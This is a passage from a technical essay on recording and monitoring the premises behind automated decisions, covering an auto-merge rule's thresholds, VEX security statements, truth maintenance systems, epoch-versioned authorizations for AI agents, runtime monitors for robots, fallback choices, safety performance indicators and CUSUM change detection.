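| **Evidence** | Before adoption, the server's log showed 100 such changes a week. |
| **Observable** | The number of such changes in the log over the past seven days |
| **Threshold** | More than 135 |
| **Owner** | The lead reviewer |
| **Expiry** | Six months after adoption, or when the team starts using a new tool that writes code, if that is sooner |
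| **Response** | Send every change to a reviewer until the owner has recalculated how many defects escape. |

The statement and the observable are separate because the observable can look normal when the statement is false. This can happen if some of the changes go through a second server, because the log will then show too few.

The threshold takes some arithmetic. The team tolerates one escaped defect a week and started with 0.4, so the product of volume, defect rate and the tests' miss rate can grow by a factor of 2.5. If the other two figures stayed the same, volume could reach 250, the defect rate 10% or the miss rate 25%. But three records with those limits would not protect the team, since all three figures could rise to their limits together:

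250 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 6.25 escaped defects a week

No alarm would sound. The team can instead allow each figure to grow by a factor of the cube root of 2.5, about 1.36. The limits are then 135 changes, a defect rate of 5.4% and a miss rate of 13.5%, which keep the product just below one. With these limits, the alarm would sometimes sound unnecessarily. At 200 changes a week, for example, it would sound even though only 0.8 defects would escape if the other figures had not moved. A single record for the product would be more exact, but the team would need current estimates of the defect rate and the miss rate, neither of which it can read from a log.

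The last field names a fallback, the safer behaviour a system switches to when a premise has failed or nobody can confirm it. Leveson advises writing such plans before an assumption fails, because people may be inclined to deny the problem afterwards. For the same reason, she suggests that responsibility for monitoring may belong with someone other than the project's managers. With 1,500 changes a week, the reviewers would soon have a long queue, and a manager under pressure might prefer to raise the threshold.

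Formats for automated rules often have no place for this information. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable document that tells an AI agent what it may do. Each document names an owner, lists the evidence that a rule requires and the thresholds that should lead to an audit, and can state the dates between which it is valid. A program checks, among other things, that the end date does not come before the start date. None of the ten main sections is for the beliefs about the world that justified the rules, so a document could pass all these checks after its justification had failed.

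### "Not affected" statements in software security

One kind of premise record already has a machine-readable form. When researchers find a vulnerability in a widely used software component, every product that contains the component comes under suspicion, although many of them are safe. A supplier can publish a VEX document, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, which gives the product's status as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines five standard reasons for the status "not affected". Each is a claim about the product, and an ordinary change to the product can make it false:

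| Reason | Claim | A change that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| **Component not present** | The product does not include the component. | A developer adds a library that contains it. |
| **Vulnerable code not present** | The product includes the component, but without the faulty code. | A developer upgrades to a version that has the fault. |
| **Vulnerable code not in execute path** | The product contains the faulty code but never runs it. | A new feature calls it. |
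| **Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary** | The code may run, but an attacker cannot use it to cause harm without exploiting another vulnerability. | A function that used a fixed value begins to accept users' input. |
| **Inline mitigations already exist** | A built-in protection blocks the attack. | A developer removes the protection. |

The third reason applied to some products during Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. According to CISA, applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers were safe, because the faulty code was in a different part of the library. The reason would no longer hold if a developer later used OpenSSL to encrypt connections. Another of the agency's examples resembles the unprotected variable on Ariane 5. A multiplication that could overflow its allotted memory is harmless if one of the two numbers is always 1, but only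 while every part of the program keeps that number at 1.

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, provides a sample statement that lists a program called 5-Spot as "not affected" because it does not parse XML, a common data format, from untrusted sources. If a developer later adds a feature that lets customers upload XML files, a customer's security scanner that relies on the old statement will keep hiding the warning, and each clean report will be a stale pass. The sample identifies the product without a version number, so the statement is not limited to the release its author examined.

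The stated reason also has to be the real one. *What is OpenVEX*, a guide to one VEX format from the security company Chainguard, includes a sample statement labeled "component not present", with the explanation that a custom patch removed the vulnerable code. By CISA's definitions, that explanation belongs with "vulnerable code not present". A tool that relied on the label would check whether someone had added the component, and would miss an update that overwrote the patch.

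A VEX statement covers the first field of the premise record well and some of the others poorly. CISA does not require the statement to include a test for the stated reason or a date for rechecking it, and the reason is optional. The agency describes the reason as an assertion by the document's author that a customer may accept or reject. But because a program can read the reason, a supplier could link it to the tests that run whenever the code changes, and withdraw the statement as soon as the product starts to run the faulty code.

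### Truth maintenance

Learning that a premise has failed is of little use to people who don't know they depend on it. Leveson gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had two rubber seals in each joint. Engineers assumed that the seals would fail independently. Tests refuted this many years before the fatal launch, but nobody recorded the change in the database at the NASA centre that made the launch decision.

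Artificial intelligence researchers worked on the general problem in the 1970s and 1980s, because programs that reason from assumptions have to withdraw conclusions when an assumption turns out to be false. In "A Truth Maintenance System" (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that stores each belief with its justifications, each of which lists the beliefs it depends on. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications is satisfied, and "out" otherwise. An "out" belief may still be true, but the program has no current reason to hold it.

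Suppose the auto-merge team has recorded two premises:

- **V**: no more than 135 small changes arrive each week.
- **T**: the tests miss no more than 13.5% of defective changes.

The team has also approved three things. It allows auto-merging because of V and T together. Auto-merging also needs the defect rate to stay low, which the example takes as settled. The team has lent one of its reviewers to another team, because small changes now merge without review. It also gives its own staff a new build of the product every night. It considered either of two reasons sufficient for the nightly build: so few changes go in that someone can undo a bad one by hand, which needs V, and the tests catch most defects, which needs T.

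Then coding agents arrive, volume reaches 1,500 and the team retracts V. Doyle's program follows the links from V to everything that cites it. Auto-merging loses its only justification and goes out. The loan of the reviewer cites auto-merging, so it goes out too, although volume doesn't appear in its record. The nightly build loses one justification but stays in because of the other. Later the team measures the tests' miss rate at 30% and retracts T, so the nightly build goes out as well.

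| Approval | Justification | Premise sets that support it | After V fails | After T also fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto-merging** | V and T | {V, T} | Out | Out |
| **Loan of a reviewer** | Auto-merging is approved | {V, T} | Out | Out |
| **Nightly build** | V, or T | {V} and {T} | In | Out |

Doyle's program also has to guard against circular support. Suppose the team had also justified auto-merging on the grounds that staff would find any bad changes in the nightly build, and justified the nightly build on the grounds that auto-merging was working well. Each approval would then support the other, and both could stay in after V and T had failed. The program therefore lets a belief be in only if some chain of justifications leads back to support that does not depend on the belief itself.

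The third column of the table shows a different approach, from Johan de Kleer's "An Assumption-Based TMS" (1986). His system labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that can support it. An approval survives the loss of V if its label contains a set without V. The nightly build has {T}, but the other two approvals have no such set. The team can check this before V fails, and no retraction has to spread from belief to belief. Doyle's program keeps only one current state, so it would have to retract V, work out the consequences and then restore it.

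The labels can become very large, because n assumptions can be combined into 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions. Keeping only the smallest sufficient sets helps, but not always enough. If an approval needs ten conditions, and each condition has its own two premises, either of which can establish it, the 20 premises produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest sets. A team with a dozen records will not notice this, but an organisation with thousands of premises and many alternative justifications might. Such an organisation could store only the links and recompute the consequences when a premise fails.

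Neither system observes the world, so somebody has to report that V is false. Somebody must also have recorded that auto-merging depends on V. If the team had cited only T, auto-merging would have stayed in at 1,500 changes a week.

### Versioned authorizations for AI agents

Even when a system withdraws an approval promptly, an action it approved earlier may still be waiting to happen. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, addresses this delay between approval and action. It treats an agent's permissions as conclusions from evidence, connected by a dependency graph much like the ones above. For instance, an evaluation may show that a trading agent is safe while market prices are fairly stable. If the market becomes turbulent, the evaluation is still a valid record of the test but no longer applies,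 and the agent may lose its permission to trade alone even though nobody has changed the agent or the written policy.

The system gives the agent's current overall authority a version number, called an epoch, and attaches that number to each action it approves. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. When the order is about to execute, a gateway compares the two numbers and rejects the order because they differ. The agent may apply again under the new limit.

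An approval can also become stale while the agent's overall authority stays the same. Suppose the agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and an $8,000 order has received the compliance clearance it needs. If the compliance department withdraws the clearance while the order is waiting, the agent's limit is still $10,000, so the epoch does not change. Shajari therefore adds an optional second number, the authorization-basis version, which changes when something that a particular approval depends on changes. An order with the old number has to go through authorization again.

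Some changes should advance neither number, because otherwise the system would keep rejecting sound approvals. The system uses the dependency graph to find the approvals that a change might affect, then re-evaluates them. In the auto-merge example, if volume rose from 100 to 120 changes a week, the system would recheck the volume premise but leave the approval in place.

The evidence so far covers only part of the design. Shajari tested the rejection of orders with an old epoch in a prototype connected to a simulated broker. The prototype does not include the authorization-basis version, so the example of the order with the withdrawn clearance has not been tested. A check just before execution also leaves a short gap in which authority could change before the order takes effect. To close that gap, the broker's system, or whichever system carries out the action, must perform the comparison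 and the action as a single step. If nobody detects that a premise has failed, both numbers stay the same and the gateway accepts the order.

### Premises that nobody has listed

All these methods depend on a list of premises, and no such list is complete. The premise that turns out to be false and causes harm may be one that seemed too obvious to list. The auto-merge rule, for example, also depends on the server's clock working, on nobody having stolen a programmer's password, and on the tests running on the same code that gets merged, and there are always more. Nobody can state in advance every condition that an action needs in order to succeed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called this the qualification problem.

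Dewar and colleagues, who originated assumption-based planning, acknowledge that planners cannot know when they have found every assumption, and Dewar says that planners cannot hope to identify every way in which a plan might fail. Dewar and colleagues expect the list of assumptions to improve with repetition and with new readers. Dewar recommends showing it to outsiders with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", to invite them to add whatever seems obvious to them. He reports that a typical application finds one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. This shows that the search is worthwhile, but not how many such assumptions it misses.

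An incomplete list is still useful, because many accidents involve premises that people had already stated. The Überlingen assumptions about staffing and training were part of the system's design, but they had no owner. NASA's engineers had tested the assumption about Challenger's seals, but it was not linked to the launch decision. A longer list would not have helped in either case.

People may assume that a list of premises is complete. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper about the security of AI agents, proposes that systems keep a register of what their operators still do not understand, alongside the assumptions they have identified. For the auto-merge team, an entry might read "we have not examined whether the tests suit code written by agents". The entry gives a reviewer somewhere to start, though it is not yet a premise with a threshold. It also makes people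 less likely to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the tests are suitable.

The team can also monitor whether a rule is achieving its purpose. If the team counts the defects that customers report, a rise from less than one a week to 27 will show that some premise has failed, even if nobody had listed it. Leveson similarly says that any occurrence of a hazard that engineers thought they had eliminated should trigger a complete review of the safety process, even if no accident follows. Reviewers should ask why no indicator gave a warning, since the reason for one omission may lead them to others. This evidence arrives only after defects have reached customers. For a purpose such as preventing a collision between aircraft, unlisted premises matter most, because waiting for a failure to reveal them is not acceptable.

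## Monitors for premises that can be observed directly

The easiest premises to monitor concern a current state that a sensor or program can read, such as how much room a queue has or how fast a vehicle is moving. A monitor can compare each reading with a limit and switch the system to its fallback when the reading passes that limit. Someone still has to work out which readings matter, how often to take them and what the fallback should be. Premises about rates need other methods, because a defect rate, for example, can't be read from any single change.

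### From a safety proof to a runtime test

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) is a method for deriving a test of whether a machine and its surroundings still match a model that has been mathematically proved safe.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, describe how to use it on a robot that drives among moving obstacles, such as people. The robot moves at speed v, accelerates at up to A, brakes at b, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. Obstacles may turn and change speed as they like, but the model assumes that none of them ever moves faster than V. The method has four steps:

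1. The engineers prove the model safe. In the model, the robot may always brake, may stay still once it has stopped, and may accelerate or choose a new curve only if every obstacle is farther away than a certain safe distance. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot following these rules never touches an obstacle while the robot is moving.
2. They derive a condition on successive measurements. It is true if at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. The model contains differential equations and open choices, which a moving robot has no time to work through, so a theorem prover converts the condition into ordinary arithmetic in advance.
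3. The robot tests the condition as it drives. The measured speed of the obstacle must be at most V, and the controller's latest decision must be one that the model permits. If the decision is to accelerate, the obstacle must also be beyond the safe distance.
4. If no run of the model could have produced the measurements, the proof no longer covers the robot, and the robot switches to a fallback such as stopping.

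The safe distance is:

v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The first term is the robot's stopping distance. The second is how far an obstacle can approach while the robot brakes. The rest allows for the delay of up to ε seconds before the controller can react, during which the robot may still be accelerating. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, with A and b both 1 m/s² and ε at 0.05 seconds, the safe distance is 1.70 metres if V is 1 m/s and 2.80 metres if V is 2 m/s.

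The derived condition covers everything that the model allows to change, so it can expose a false premise that nobody was worried about. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a bouncing ball. To keep the proof simple, the model assumes that the ball rebounds at the speed at which it landed, and the proof shows that it never rises above its starting height. If x is the ball's height, v its velocity, g the strength of gravity, and x⁺ and v⁺ the next measurements, the main part of the condition is:

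2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²

Suppose a real ball lands at 10 m/s and rebounds at 8 m/s. Its height is zero at both measurements, so the left side is 0, but the right side is 100 − 64 = 36. The condition fails because real balls lose speed when they bounce. The ball is still safe, since it doesn't rise as high after a slower rebound. The alarm means only that this proof doesn't cover the ball, though one that allowed for the lost speed could.

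### What a passing monitor guarantees

While the monitor's checks pass, the safety proof applies to what the robot is actually doing. The proof establishes only "passive safety", which means that the robot is standing still whenever a collision happens. A robot meets this standard even if it stops in front of someone who is running and that person falls over it.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property, in which the robot leaves obstacles enough room to stop as well. That proof needs two more premises, a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the obstacles. These are harder to monitor than an obstacle's speed, because a robot can measure how fast a stranger is walking but can't measure in advance how quickly the stranger will react.

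Monitoring a rule's purpose directly would raise the alarm too late. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stay at least a foot from other cars. By the time the gap is smaller than that, a collision may be unavoidable, so a useful monitor has to react while a safe action is still available.

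The monitor sits between the controller and the motors, so it can replace a bad decision before it takes effect, but it can detect that the surroundings have departed from the model only after this has happened. Suppose the robot above assumes a maximum obstacle speed of 1 m/s and is driving at 1 m/s when a cyclist 1.71 metres away comes straight at it at 2 m/s. The monitor detects the excess speed and the robot brakes at once. Stopping takes one second, in which the robot would cover 0.5 metres and the cyclist 2 metres, so they would need to start 2.5 metres apart to avoid a collision. They collide after about 0.64 seconds, with the robot still moving at 0.36 m/s. Without the monitor, the controller could have accelerated for one more cycle, because 1.71 metres is just over its safe distance, and the robot would have been moving at about 0.49 m/s on impact.

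For this reason, Mitsch and Platzer guarantee the fallback only if there is a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. If the designers know that nothing in the building exceeds 2 m/s, they can make the robot keep enough distance to stop in time. Without such a limit, the monitor still detects departures when it samples, but the fallback is only a best effort.

### Sensor error and unmeasured quantities

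So far the robot's measurements have been exact. Real sensors have errors, so the monitor can only test whether some set of possible true values close enough to the readings would fit the model.

Comparing each reading with the one before it is then too lenient. In an example from Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which the model takes to be constant, with a sensor that may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. Two readings of the same speed can differ by 0.2, so a monitor that compares successive readings has to accept any difference up to that size. If the speed creeps upwards, every comparison may pass. Mitsch and Platzer's remedy is to keep a running range of the true values that fit all the readings so far. Here is how it would work on three invented readings:

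| Reading | True speeds that fit this reading | True speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | None |

Successive readings differ by only 0.15, so the pairwise test passes each time. But no constant speed fits all three readings, and the monitor can detect this from the running range at the third reading. It needs to store only the two ends of the range.

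Both tests assume that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1, and neither can be relied on to detect when this premise fails. For example, a sensor jammed at 0.5 reports a constant speed, which is what the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer leave such faults to a separate process that compares several sensors.

Some quantities have no sensor. When a car's wheels slip, its actual acceleration differs from what the controller commanded, and the controller can estimate the difference only afterwards, from the change in speed. The monitor tests whether some amount of slip within the permitted range could explain that change. If the test passes, an acceptable explanation exists, but it may not be the right one.

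Mitsch and Platzer measured the effect in 50-step simulations, repeated 100 times with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With a noisy sensor on a water tank, about 6% of the monitor's passes were misses, and it raised false alarms on about 7% of the sound steps. For a train model, there were no misses and about 2% false alarms. A miss isn't necessarily dangerous, because the proof requires the controller to choose actions that are safe for every true value the reading allows. The researchers also generated monitors for the ground robot but did not simulate them.

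A reading such as "obstacle speed" also depends on software first recognising an obstacle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a runtime monitor is only as valid as the representations that turn physical states into something it can test. If a camera fails, the monitor can return "unable to determine", like Jeon's repaired release gate. If the camera works but the software fails to detect a person in dark clothing, there is no speed to compare with V, so the monitor returns a vacuous pass.

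### How often to sample

A monitor that takes readings at intervals may raise the alarm too late. Let m be the margin, which is how much further a quantity can worsen after it crosses the alarm threshold before the premise fails. Let r be the fastest rate at which it can worsen. In the worst case, the quantity crosses the threshold just after a reading. Up to Δ seconds then pass until the next reading, d more until the monitor recognises the problem, and τ more until the fallback takes effect. The fallback is certain to be in time only if:

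m > r(Δ + d + τ)

Consider a server that confirms every message it accepts, on the premise that its queue has room. If the queue fills up, the server loses messages that it has already confirmed. The monitor raises an alarm when fewer than 1,000 slots are free, and the queue fills at up to 40 slots a second. Detection takes 2 seconds and the fallback another 8. The number of slots that could fill before the fallback takes effect depends on the sampling interval:

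Every 10 seconds: 40 × (10 + 2 + 8) = 800 slots

Every 20 seconds: 40 × (20 + 2 + 8) = 1,200 slots

The interval between readings has to be shorter than 15 seconds. With a reading every 10 seconds, at least 200 slots are still free when the fallback starts, but with one every 20 seconds, the server could lose 200 confirmed messages.

More frequent readings help only up to a point. Detection and response alone use up 400 slots, so if the alarm threshold were 400 free slots, even continuous monitoring would be too late. Raising the threshold gives the fallback more time, but the alarm will sound during more busy spells that would have ended on their own.

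The rate r is also a premise. If a new customer makes the queue fill at 60 slots a second, sampling every 10 seconds requires a margin of more than 1,200 slots, and the monitor that was adequate last month no longer is. It will still take readings on schedule and report no problem until the queue is nearly full. The team should therefore record the assumed rate alongside the threshold and monitor that rate too.

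The robot's safe distance follows from similar reasoning. The margin is the distance between robot and obstacle, and the rate is the speed at which they approach each other. If the robot holds its speed of 1 m/s until it brakes, and an obstacle approaches at 1 m/s, they close at 2 m/s. The delay and the braking time total 1.05 seconds, so the simple condition requires 2.1 metres. The exact formula, with A set to zero, gives 1.6 metres, because the gap closes more slowly as the robot brakes. A team that knows only the worst rate has to keep the larger margin.

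A premise can fail and recover between two readings, even when readings are frequent. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) proposes monitors that contain a model of continuous change to cover the time between readings. This works for a vehicle, whose position a second from now depends on its speed and acceleration, but less well for a premise that someone can change at will.

Gopinath gives the limiting case, in which periodic monitoring cannot protect an irreversible action because its premise can fail arbitrarily fast beforehand. In the condition above, r then has no upper limit, so no margin is large enough. "The customer has not cancelled this transfer" is such a premise, because it goes from true to false in one step, with no intermediate stage at which an alarm could sound. A bank that checks for cancellations every second can still send money a tenth of a second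 after a customer cancels. To prevent this, it would have to make the check and the transfer a single operation, as Shajari proposes for AI agents' orders, or hold each transfer for a period in which it can still be reversed.

These times belong in the premise record. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends specifying how often the monitor updates its signal and when the response is due. The record for the auto-merge rule had neither. A weekly count was frequent enough for a team that could undo a bad merge, but it would be too infrequent for the queue. The framework also recommends watching for gradual decline. A robot that keeps having to replan its route, or whose safety filter intervenes more and more often, may be losing its safety margin even though no single event counts as a failure.

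### Choosing a fallback

When a premise fails, a system can stop, restrict what it does, ask a person, or continue with a warning. Each of these has premises of its own, as the message server shows:

| Fallback | What the server does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | Refuses all new messages | Senders keep refused messages and try again later. |
| **Restrict** | Accepts only urgent messages | Urgent messages arrive no faster than the server can process them. |
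| **Ask a person** | Waits for an operator's decision | The operator answers before the queue is full. |
| **Continue with a warning** | Accepts everything and alerts the team | The team can recover lost messages or tolerate losing them. |

Asking a person greatly increases the response time, even though it can seem the most cautious choice. With a reading every 10 seconds and 2 seconds for detection, the margin of 1,000 slots leaves less than 13 seconds for the operator to decide and for the decision to take effect. If those two steps take five minutes, the server needs a margin of more than 40 × (10 + 2 + 300) = 12,480 slots. A team that wants a person's judgement but can't keep such a large margin could restrict the system first and ask afterwards.

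Issuing a warning while continuing to apply a rule does not by itself protect the rule's purpose. It can still be right when the harm is small or reversible, or when the alternatives are worse. An aircraft cannot stop in flight because a sensor reading doesn't match a model, and its pilots may be safest if they continue with a warning light on.

Stopping can be dangerous on the ground as well. Mitsch and colleagues point out that a robot can stop where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. Their stronger property guards against this, but only if the other vehicle brakes and reacts as well as the proof assumes. Gopinath likewise warns against treating either stopping or asking for approval as always safe, and notes that a safe restriction can prevent the system from doing something it is required to do.

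He also argues that a fallback's guarantee must not depend, without qualification, on the premise whose failure triggered it. The robot's braking breaks this rule in the cyclist example. The proof that braking is safe assumes that obstacles move at 1 m/s or less, but the robot was braking because an obstacle was moving faster than that. An independent fallback would need a proof that covers faster obstacles, and the robot would have to keep the distance required by that proof even while the original premise still held.

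The auto-merge team's fallback has the same weakness. It sends every change to a reviewer, but the reviewers cannot keep up with 1,500 a week, so the fallback cannot handle the increase in volume that triggers it. The server could instead merge the first 135 small changes each week and hold the rest. That would delay a lot of work, but it wouldn't depend on how many changes arrive, though it would still depend on the other two premises. With 6% of changes defective and the tests missing 30% of those, 135 merges would let through about 2.4 defects a week, over the limit of one. To stay within the limit, the team would have to cut the number of merges to 55.

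Monitors can fail too, and the system needs a planned response when they do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted services and too many alerts among the causes, and says that critical protection on the machine must keep working when a central monitor or remote service fails. For instance, if the message server's monitor sends no reading for 15 seconds, the server should treat the queue's state as unknown and start the fallback, because it may not have time to wait for another reading.

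### Assumption monitors in a safety argument

A fallback deals with the immediate danger, but people who relied on the failed premise also need to know that their reasons for trusting the system have changed. In safety-critical industries, they often set out these reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim such as "the robot is safe to operate" into smaller goals and attaches evidence to each. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching monitors to the goals as well.

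In this framework, an engineer labels a goal as having a runtime assumption monitor and adds two fields. `monitor_expr` contains the condition to test, and `monitor_id` links the goal to the monitor's logs and to any action taken in response. When the condition fails, the system marks the goal "Reopened" and attaches the log entry. For the ground robot, the goal might be "the robot never hits anyone while moving", and the condition "measured obstacle speed is at most 1 m/s". The cyclist would then cause the robot to brake within a fraction of a second. Separately, the goal would stay open until someone had dealt with the false premise.

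After a persistent alarm or a change to the system, engineers sort the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. They decide which evidence to renew first from the importance of each goal and the cost estimates recorded at the design stage. For the ground robot, this could be quick, because Mitsch and colleagues' proof holds for every value of V. The engineers could raise V to 2 m/s without proving anything again, but the robot would be slower. With an obstacle 1.25 metres away, the highest speed at which it may still accelerate would fall from 0.77 to 0.45 m/s.

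Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate the framework with a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot has two fallback modes. It slows down when radiation exceeds a lower threshold, and it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it when radiation exceeds a higher one. In both modes it ignores its operator, so that nobody can override the safety rules. The researchers used a model checker to verify that the robot always stops completely in the retrieval mode. This doesn't show that stopping is the right fallback, because the robot stops where radiation is dangerous and a person may have to go there to fetch it. Elsewhere the paper describes the same mode as an immediate withdrawal, which would carry different risks.

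The researchers have built only the design stage. Their software reruns the model checker whenever an engineer saves the file listing the properties to verify, and then regenerates the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers add the monitor fields by hand, and the monitors are future work, so the software does not yet respond to changes in the building. The model includes an assumed probability that the robot strays into a forbidden zone at each step. If the real probability rose because someone had rearranged the store, the software could regenerate the argument with the old figure, and every goal would still appear to have up-to-date evidence.

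## Monitors for premises about rates and distributions

The auto-merge team believes that its tests miss 10% of defective changes. A single miss is consistent with that belief, because a 10% miss rate implies occasional misses. Even ten defective changes are too few to be sure whether the rate has risen. The tests would miss three or more of the ten about 7% of the time if the rate were still 10%, and about 62% of the time if it had risen to 30%. A monitor for a rate therefore has to combine evidence from many cases, and it will sometimes raise a false alarm. The team has to decide how many false alarms it will accept in order to detect a real failure of the premise sooner.

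### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires manufacturers to connect measurements of this kind to a safety case, which is an assurance case for the product's safety. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) describes a safety performance indicator, or SPI, as a metric, a threshold and a link to a claim in the safety case. The metric's values come from observing the product. If they cross the threshold, the claim is false, and the manufacturer has to find the cause and respond. The response can range from lowering the product's speed to grounding the whole fleet.

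An SPI is tied to a specific claim, whereas a key performance indicator (KPI) measures how well a product or project is doing in general. For the auto-merge team, the average time from submission to merge is a KPI. It probably improved when the coding agents arrived, and it has no bearing on how many defects escape. "The tests miss no more than 13.5% of defective changes" could be an SPI, because the team's case for auto-merging depends on it. The miss rate without the threshold would not be enough, because a team that knows only that the rate is 12% cannot tell whether auto-merging is still justified.

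In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) attach an SPI to a program that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, the program found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%). In a driving simulator, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the program misses in each video frame and counts a violation if the share is too high. The simulator supplies the true positions of the cones, which a car on a real road would not have.

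The method lowers confidence in the claim as soon as a violation occurs and raises it gradually while there are none. After ten missed cones in a row, a standard Bayesian update that gave old and new evidence equal weight would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%.

Some SPIs are lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Others, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, are leading indicators like Leveson's. UL 4600 does not allow manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with what later happened, since a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm.

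Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false even while its SPI is within its threshold, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an SPI. They propose, but have not yet tested, "meta-SPIs" to reveal such gaps. One detects losses that occurred although no lower-level SPI had crossed its threshold. Another detects new violations that arrive before engineers have finished analysing the previous ones.

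### Detecting a change with CUSUM

The team has to decide how many observations to average before comparing a rate with a threshold. Suppose it has tested 1,000 defects and missed 100, and the miss rate then rises to 30%. The average over the whole history would not pass a threshold of 13.5% until the team had tested another 212 defects. If the team averaged only the last ten defects, the average would exceed the threshold about a quarter of the time even if the miss rate were still 10%.

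CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this choice. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in industry. It keeps a score, S, and updates it after each observation x:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

Here p₀(x) is the probability of the observation if the premise holds, and p₁(x) is its probability if the premise has failed in a particular way. An observation that is more likely after a failure raises the score, and one that is less likely lowers it. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a long run of good results cannot offset later bad ones.

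The auto-merge team cannot apply this to ordinary merges, because nobody knows at the time which defects the tests have missed. It can plant some instead. An engineer takes a sound change of under 50 lines, inserts a known defect, runs the tests, records whether they catch it and then discards the change. Let p₀ be a miss rate of 10%, p₁ a miss rate of 30% and h = 3. Each result then changes the score by a fixed amount:

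Missed: log(0.30/0.10) ≈ +1.10

Caught: log(0.70/0.90) ≈ −0.25

Here is an invented run of eight planted defects:

| Planted defect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| **Score** | 0 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.95 | 1.69 | 2.79 | 2.54 | 3.64 |

The fourth miss takes the score past 3 and the alarm sounds. This run had more misses than a 30% miss rate would usually produce. At that rate, the score rises by an average of 0.30 × 1.10 − 0.70 × 0.25, or about 0.154, for each planted defect, so reaching 3 takes roughly 3/0.154 ≈ 20 planted defects. The exact average is about 17, because the score can't fall below zero and some catches therefore don't lower it by the full amount. If the team plants ten defects a week, it will detect the change in about two weeks. That may be too slow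 with 27 real defects escaping each week, in which case the team would have to plant more.

The monitor itself relies on the premise that the planted defects resemble the real ones. If the engineer copies mistakes that the team's programmers used to make, the tests will go on missing 10% of them, and the score will stay near zero even if the tests miss 30% of the coding agents' mistakes.

### Delay against false alarms

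A higher h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give two results that describe this exchange. While nothing has changed, the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least eʰ. And if a method has to run for an average of γ observations before a false alarm, its delay in detecting a real change is at least about log γ divided by the average rise per observation, which is 0.154 in the example. The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. For the auto-merge team, the averages are approximately:

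| h | Planted defects before a false alarm | Planted defects needed to detect a rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 74 | 10 |
| **3** | 240 | 17 |
| **5** | 2,000 | 29 |

At ten planted defects a week, raising h from 3 to 5 delays detection by just over a week and lengthens the average time before a false alarm from about six months to nearly four years. The guaranteed minimum of eʰ is cautious, since it is only 20 planted defects for h = 3.

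Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same average time before a false alarm. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the team knows both p₀ and p₁. In practice, p₁ is a guess about how the premise will fail, and a poor guess can delay the alarm. With the scores above, misses outweigh catches only when the miss rate is above 18.6%. If the rate settled at 16%, the premise would be false, since its recorded limit is 13.5%, but the score would keep drifting back towards zero and only an unusual run of misses would trigger the alarm.

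The team could set p₁ to 13.5% instead. Each planted defect would then provide much less evidence, because a miss is only slightly more likely at 13.5% than at 10%. The same rough calculation gives a delay of about 480 planted defects, or 48 weeks. Any method needs many observations to detect a small change in a rate, so the team has to decide which changes are bad enough to need a quick response.

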